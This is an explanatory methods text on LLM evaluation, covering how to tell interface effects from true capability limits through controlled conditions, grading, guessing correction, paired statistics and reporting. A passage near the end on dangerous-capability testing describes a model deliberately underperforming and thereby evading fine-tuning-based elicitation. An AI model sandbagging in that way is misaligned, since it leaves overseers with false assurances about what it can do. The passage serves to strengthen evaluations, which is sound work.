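Training a model to recall one forgotten fact need not help it recall another, because it may have stored the first too weakly to produce it and learned the second in only one direction. Fine-tuning could still teach a habit that helps with many facts, such as listing related ones before answering. To test this, researchers could train a model on half of the WikiProfile facts that it encodes but fails to recall, then test it on the other half. Facts that the model doesn't encode would serve as a control. If accuracy rose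 much more for the encoded facts, the training would have improved recall rather than guessing.

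## Experiments that separate interface effects from capability limits

Many of the experiments described above changed several things at once. Munjal and colleagues, for example, used different sampling methods for base and chat models. A more careful design can test whether a model has stored facts that a plain chat question fails to elicit. Most steps in this design also work for testing other abilities.

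### Keep the weights and the questions fixed

The tester needs a model whose weights stay fixed, and should ask it every question in every condition. An open model is the safest choice because a company can change a commercial service without notice, as Fan suspected had happened with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured the effect of thinking by switching it on and off in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B through a setting in the chat template. The questions, prompts, sampling settings and grader were the same in both modes. On 90 competition problems from AIME, thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 19% to 72%. Since the weights were identical, the 53-point difference is an interface effect. A comparison with a different reasoning model would have mixed in differences in training data and size.

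The tester also has to check that the change took effect. According to Althoubi, another researcher tried to switch off thinking in a commercial model, and the provider accepted the setting but ignored it. Counting the tokens in each condition would reveal the problem.

### Change one part of the interface at a time

In WikiProfile, Calderon and colleagues compared bare questions with tasks that followed a passage. Replacing a chat question with an unfinished sentence after a passage can change the template, the prompt's length and content, and the form of the task. Intermediate conditions separate these changes.

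| Condition | Change from the row above |
|---|---|
| Question in the chat template | – |
| Same question in plain text | Template removed |
| Question after an unrelated passage | Longer prompt |
| Question after a relevant passage of the same length | Relevant information added |
| Unfinished sentence after the relevant passage | Completion replaces question |

The joined pieces served the same purpose in the tests of sharded conversations. The effect of a change can also depend on the other parts of the interface. Suppose removing the template raises accuracy from 60% to 66% without a passage but only from 80% to 81% with one. A tester who made only one of these comparisons would misjudge how much the template matters, so all four combinations are worth testing.

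Software can change a question without the tester noticing. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on safety benchmarks, both directly and through scaffolds, which are programs that pass a request through several model calls. The map-reduce scaffold, which splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers, lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points. In a check of 150 questions, 75 had answer options before the split, but at most five still had them at any one position afterwards. Most copies therefore received an open-ended question, so the scaffold had changed the question format as well as the procedure. Gringras also tested a version that gave every copy the options, which removes the difference in format.

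### Match information, examples, samples and computation

Each condition should give the model the same facts, worked examples and number of attempts, and use the same temperature and answer-length limit, except where one of these is being tested.

Thinking is harder to match because it uses more computation. Althoubi found that the Qwen3 models wrote an average of 6,324 tokens per problem with thinking and 1,405 without it. One way to compensate is to have the model answer several times without thinking and take the most common answer. Eight such answers use about 11,000 tokens, more than a single answer with thinking uses, but they raised average accuracy by only 4.6 points, whereas thinking raised the accuracy of a single answer by 10 to 15 points. The filler text that Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues used is a better match for testing whether the content of the thinking matters.

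Longer answers may also run out of tokens more often. Althoubi decided in advance that the share of replies with a readable answer should differ by no more than 2 percentage points between the two modes. The largest difference was 1.9 points, on AIME, far too small to explain a 53-point gain.

Different starting scores can make the same method look more useful in one condition than in another. On Math-500, taking the most common of eight answers raised accuracy by 3.5 points for models without thinking and by 1.1 points for models with it. But the models with thinking already scored about 95%, so they had less room to improve. Both groups gained about a quarter of the points they had been missing. Althoubi withdrew a claim that the method helped models without thinking three times as much.

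### Grade every condition in the same way

A difference in grading can look like a difference in what the model knows. Gringras asked five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. With open-ended questions, the models scored 19.6 points better on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) but 9.2 points worse on MMLU. Because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, Gringras accepts that these differences reflect the whole procedure, including the grading. In the same study, a scoring rule that looked for typical refusal phrases would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

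To prevent this, the tester can copy the final answer out of every reply, strip the formatting and show the grader only the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, so the grader can't tell which condition the answer came from. Copying can fail more often in one format, so a person should also check a random sample of full replies from each condition. Even a small difference in grading errors can create a gap in scores. If a model is right 80% of the time in both formats, but the grading misses 2% of its right answers in free-form replies and 10% in JSON, its scores will be 78.4% and 72%.

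Answers that can't be scored because of their format need their own category. Gemma-3-12B gave a calculated value instead of an option letter in 7% of its replies to Althoubi's multiple-choice science questions. Counting these replies as wrong would be fair if a program needs the letter, but not if the experiment is meant to measure what the model knows.

### Choose prompts on separate questions

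If a tester tries many prompts and reports the best score, that score will partly reflect luck. Suppose 20 prompts each have a true accuracy of 60%, and their random errors are independent. On a set of 100 questions, the best of them would score about 69% on average. The tester should choose the prompt on one set of questions and measure its accuracy on another.

Every condition should also get the same effort, including the same labeled examples for training a probe or improving a prompt. If the claim is meant to be general, the final test questions should come from a different source than those examples. Althoubi fitted a combination of six signals on Math-500 to choose between answers, but it brought no improvement on four other benchmarks.

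Writing predictions down in advance prevents another kind of selection, in which researchers keep trying analyses until one agrees with them. Althoubi recorded 16 numerical predictions before running the relevant analyses. Five were wrong, and three of those led Althoubi to rewrite or withdraw a claim.

### Measure how often the model can guess

To measure how much a passage helps the model guess, the tester can add facts the model cannot know, such as recent events, and write their passages and questions in the same way.

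Suppose that on ordinary facts a model scores 60% in a plain chat and 82% when it completes a sentence in context. On unknowable facts, it scores 2% and 22%. If the model knows a share *k* of the ordinary facts and guesses the rest with success rate *g*, its accuracy is

a = k + (1 − k)g

Solving for *k* gives

k = (a − g) / (1 − g)

| | Accuracy (a) | Guessing rate (g) | Known and produced (k) |
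|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 60% | 2% | 59% |
| Completion in context | 82% | 22% | 77% |
| Difference | 22 points | | 18 points |

Guessing explains about 4 of the 22 points. It would have to succeed 56% of the time in context to explain the whole difference.

Researchers usually apply this formula to questions with a fixed list of options. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of industrial knowledge, uses it to compare formats with different guessing rates, since a score of 50% is no better than chance where guessing earns 50% but well above chance where guessing earns 25%. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, sets the guessing rate for free text and numbers at zero. That would be nearly right for the plain chat in the example, but it would miss the 22% that the model can guess from a passage. Researchers can measure the guessing rate, rather than assume it, by asking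 about unknowable facts.

The correction assumes, among other things, that the model either knows a fact fully or guesses at random. A model that can only rule out two of four options will score 50%, and its corrected score will be one third, although it knows none of the answers. A model that has learned a wrong answer doesn't guess, so for those facts the formula subtracts too much.

The guessing rate must also be the same for ordinary facts the model doesn't know as for unknowable ones. The two sets should therefore match in topic, type of answer and how strongly the passage hints at the answer. A chat model may notice that an event is too recent for it and decline to answer, which would make guessing look rarer than it is. Asking for a best guess every time reduces this problem. The difference between the two conditions would shrink to 13 points if the true guessing rate in context were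 35%, and would be 21 points if it were 10%.

The model must not have learned the supposedly unknowable facts. Choosing facts from after the stated cutoff doesn't guarantee this, because later training can add more recent news. The test also needs enough of these facts. With 200, random error alone would put the guessing rate between about 16% and 28%, and *k* in context between 75% and 79%.

Finally, *k* counts only the facts that the model both knows and produces in that condition, not everything in the weights.

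### Compare the answers question by question

Suppose a tester gives a model 500 questions, each in a free-form and a JSON version. The model answers 330 correctly in both versions, 60 only in free-form, 30 only in JSON, and 80 in neither. Its accuracy is 78% in free-form and 72% in JSON.

McNemar's test uses only the 90 questions on which the results differ. If the format made no difference, each of them would be equally likely to favour either side, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is

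(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 900 / 90 = 10

A value this large would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time (p ≈ 0.002), so chance is unlikely to explain the 6-point difference.

Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would give a much weaker result, with p about 0.03. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains why with the formula for the variance of a difference:

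Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Here A and B are the scores in the two conditions. Hard questions tend to be hard in both, so the covariance is positive and the variance of the difference is smaller. In the example, pairing narrows the 95% confidence interval for the difference from about 0.6–11.4 points to 2.3–9.7. Pairing requires no extra testing, because the tester already has the answers.

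Pairing doesn't remove the randomness in the model's replies. A model asked the same questions twice in the same format will get some right only once, so the 30 questions it answered correctly only in JSON don't necessarily show an effect of the format. Running one condition twice shows how many such differences to expect from chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) runs a similar check by comparing two samples from the same model, where no true difference exists. If that check finds a significant effect, something is wrong with the scoring or the statistics.

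Sampling several answers to each question and averaging them reduces this randomness. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, which has 164 questions. With one answer per question and no pairing, two models that score around 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. McNemar's test requires a single right-or-wrong result per question, so a tester who averages should instead calculate the standard error of the differences between the paired averages.

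Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to get stable answers, because doing so changes the behaviour under test. It can even make scores less precise, since a question the model would get right 60% of the time counts as fully right and one it would get right 40% of the time counts as fully wrong.

Error estimates also need to account for related questions. WikiProfile has ten tasks for each of its 2,150 facts, and a model that fails one task is more likely to fail the others for the same fact, so the 21,500 results are not independent. On one reading benchmark with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

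A tester who compares many interfaces is likely to find some differences by luck. With 20 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one result below p = 0.05 is 64%. The software library *evalci* (2026) therefore corrects for every comparison the tester ran, including those left out of the report. When Althoubi compared weighted voting with ordinary voting in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, five differences were significant before correction and none were afterwards.

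A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two interfaces are equivalent. If the results differ on 18% of questions, as in the example, a test with 500 questions has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 5 points. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 3,500 questions. To claim that an interface makes no practical difference, the tester has to choose a margin in advance and show that the difference falls inside it. Gringras chose 2 points, and two of the three scaffolds stayed within that margin on average, each with a drop of 0.8 points. But an average near zero can hide large effects on individual models. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

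### What different results would mean

The table assumes that the tester has matched the conditions, graded them in the same way and ruled out chance.

| Result | Conclusion it supports | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy changes when only the template or output format changes | That part of the interface affects performance | Whether the same holds for other models and tasks |
| A relevant passage helps with ordinary facts much more than with unknowable ones | The model stores facts that a bare question doesn't bring out | Whether a user could supply the same context |
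| A relevant passage helps equally with both | The passage makes answers easier to guess | Whether the model also stores some of the facts |
| Filler text helps as much as real thinking | The model benefits from extra computation | Whether thinking helps more on other questions |
| The right answer appears only in a few of many samples | The model can produce the answer | Whether it has learned the fact or guessed it |
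| A base model succeeds and its chat version fails | Chat training or the template lowers performance | Which one, until the tester gives both models plain text |
| A probe finds the right answer but no prompt does | The activations contain relevant information | Whether the model can use it, and whether a better prompt would work |
| Training on some facts restores others that are unrelated | The model already stored the restored facts | Whether other missing facts have the same cause |
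| Training on a task improves new examples of that task | The model can do the task after training | Whether training uncovered the ability or taught it |
| Every method fails, though the same methods recover a similar hidden ability in a test model | A capability limit is plausible | Whether an untried method would succeed |
| Every method fails, including on the test model | None about the ability | Everything, because the methods are too weak |

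Results often fit several rows. For example, a model might gain 18 points from context, and thinking in a plain chat might recover 12 of them. The tester could then say that most of the loss comes from how the model recalls facts and that users can avoid much of it, but the cause of the other 6 points would still be unknown.

### Why failures don't prove that an ability is missing

Failures rule out only the methods the tester tried. If 1,000 samples contain no right answer, the tester can be 95% confident that the chance of a right answer is below about 0.3% per sample, but only for that prompt and those settings. Even then, a model with a one-in-1,000 chance of success would fail all 1,000 times in 37% of such tests. Liu (2026), in *LLM Capability Limits*, proves a more abstract version of this point, that when a model may face infinitely many tasks, none of them common, no finite number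 of tests can determine what it can do across all of them.

Failure to find an ability is more informative when the same methods have found hidden abilities elsewhere, which is why it helps to include a model with a known hidden ability, like those of Greenblatt and colleagues. Suppose a tester thinks an ability is equally likely to be present or absent. If the methods find 90% of such abilities, a failure lowers the probability that it is present from 50% to 9%. If they find only 30%, a failure lowers the probability to 41%. These figures are right only if abilities are hidden in the same way in the test models as in ordinary models.

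AI companies face this problem when they want to show that a model can't do something dangerous. A low test score is reassuring only if the model will do no better in use. One argument for such a limit relies on fine-tuning:

1. The testers list the plausible reasons for the model to do worse in a test than in use, such as a poor prompt, a habit of refusing or deliberate underperformance.
2. They show that any of these faults would also affect the tasks used for fine-tuning.
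3. They show that the training gives a better result for strong answers than for weak ones.
4. They show that the training then removes the fault on the test tasks as well.

This procedure can miss a fault that affects only a few tasks. Suppose the testers split ten dangerous tasks evenly between training and testing, and the model underperforms on only one. That task has a 50% chance of being in the test half, where the training may never correct the fault. Training on the test tasks would avoid this, but it could also teach the model the ability. Making the training tasks less similar to the test tasks reduces that risk, but it also gives the testers less reason to assume that the model has the same faults on both.

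Training can also fail to bring out a model's full ability. If human graders can't tell the model's best work from its second best, they won't reward the best work more. A model trained on human examples may copy a method that suits people and do worse than it would with its own. In reinforcement learning, a model that deliberately underperforms might avoid its best strategies, so the training would never reward them. Researchers can test the whole procedure on models with known hidden abilities, but these tests can't show whether it would find an ability that nobody has managed to observe.

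The argument is strongest for simple faults that affect many answers, because almost any set of training tasks will include them. It is weaker for separate failures to recall individual facts.

It is easier to show that particular users can't elicit a capability than to show that the model lacks it. If the testers have more skill, time and computing power than those users, and better access to the model, their failure is good evidence that the users will fail too. It is weaker evidence about the whole research community, which may soon publish a better method, so testers need to repeat the tests as methods improve.

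A capability limit is a more believable explanation for errors if accuracy falls steadily as a task gets harder. If a model fails the easy versions but solves the hard ones, the failures probably come from the wording, the format or the grading.

### What published studies leave out

Readers can't apply any of these checks unless researchers report how they tested the model. Gringras and Salahshoor selected the 18,574 papers in their audit from 112,303 dated January 2022 to April 2026, in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. They could obtain readable full texts for 4,766. The table shows the percentage of these papers that disclosed each item, excluding papers to which the item didn't apply.

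| Item | Disclosed in the full text (%) |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9 |
| Whether reasoning was on or off | 21.2 |
| Date of the evaluation | 18.4 |
| Whether the model could use tools | 5.6 |
| Every applicable setting | 1.18 |

Despite these omissions, an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than the models tested. The share of papers disclosing every applicable setting rose from 0.60% in 2023 to 3.00% in 2026.

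The audit has limits. A language model read the papers, though the researchers checked its work against a sample coded by two people. The full texts came disproportionately from medicine and education. A paper passed if it mentioned a setting, even a poor one. Most importantly, nobody repeated the experiments, so the audit can't show how many conclusions would change with better elicitation.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on a programming benchmark. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that nine downgrades, such as removing reasoning and tools, would together reduce the score to 9.9%. This is weak evidence of an interface effect because six of the nine steps are estimates, and the three measured ones also involve switching to an older model.

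They propose a checklist of 13 items, including the exact model version, the date, the reasoning setting, the tools, the prompting strategy and the number of runs. A study that claims to have found an interface effect or a capability limit should also disclose:

- the complete text that the model received, including the system prompt and template
- the temperature, the token limit and the share of answers that reached the limit
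- how many prompts the researchers tried in each condition, and on which questions they chose between them
- how they extracted and graded answers, and how many answers they couldn't read
- the guessing rate in each condition and how they measured it
- which methods they tried without success, how much computation each one used, and whether it recovered a known hidden ability
- the result for every question in every condition, so that others can run paired tests
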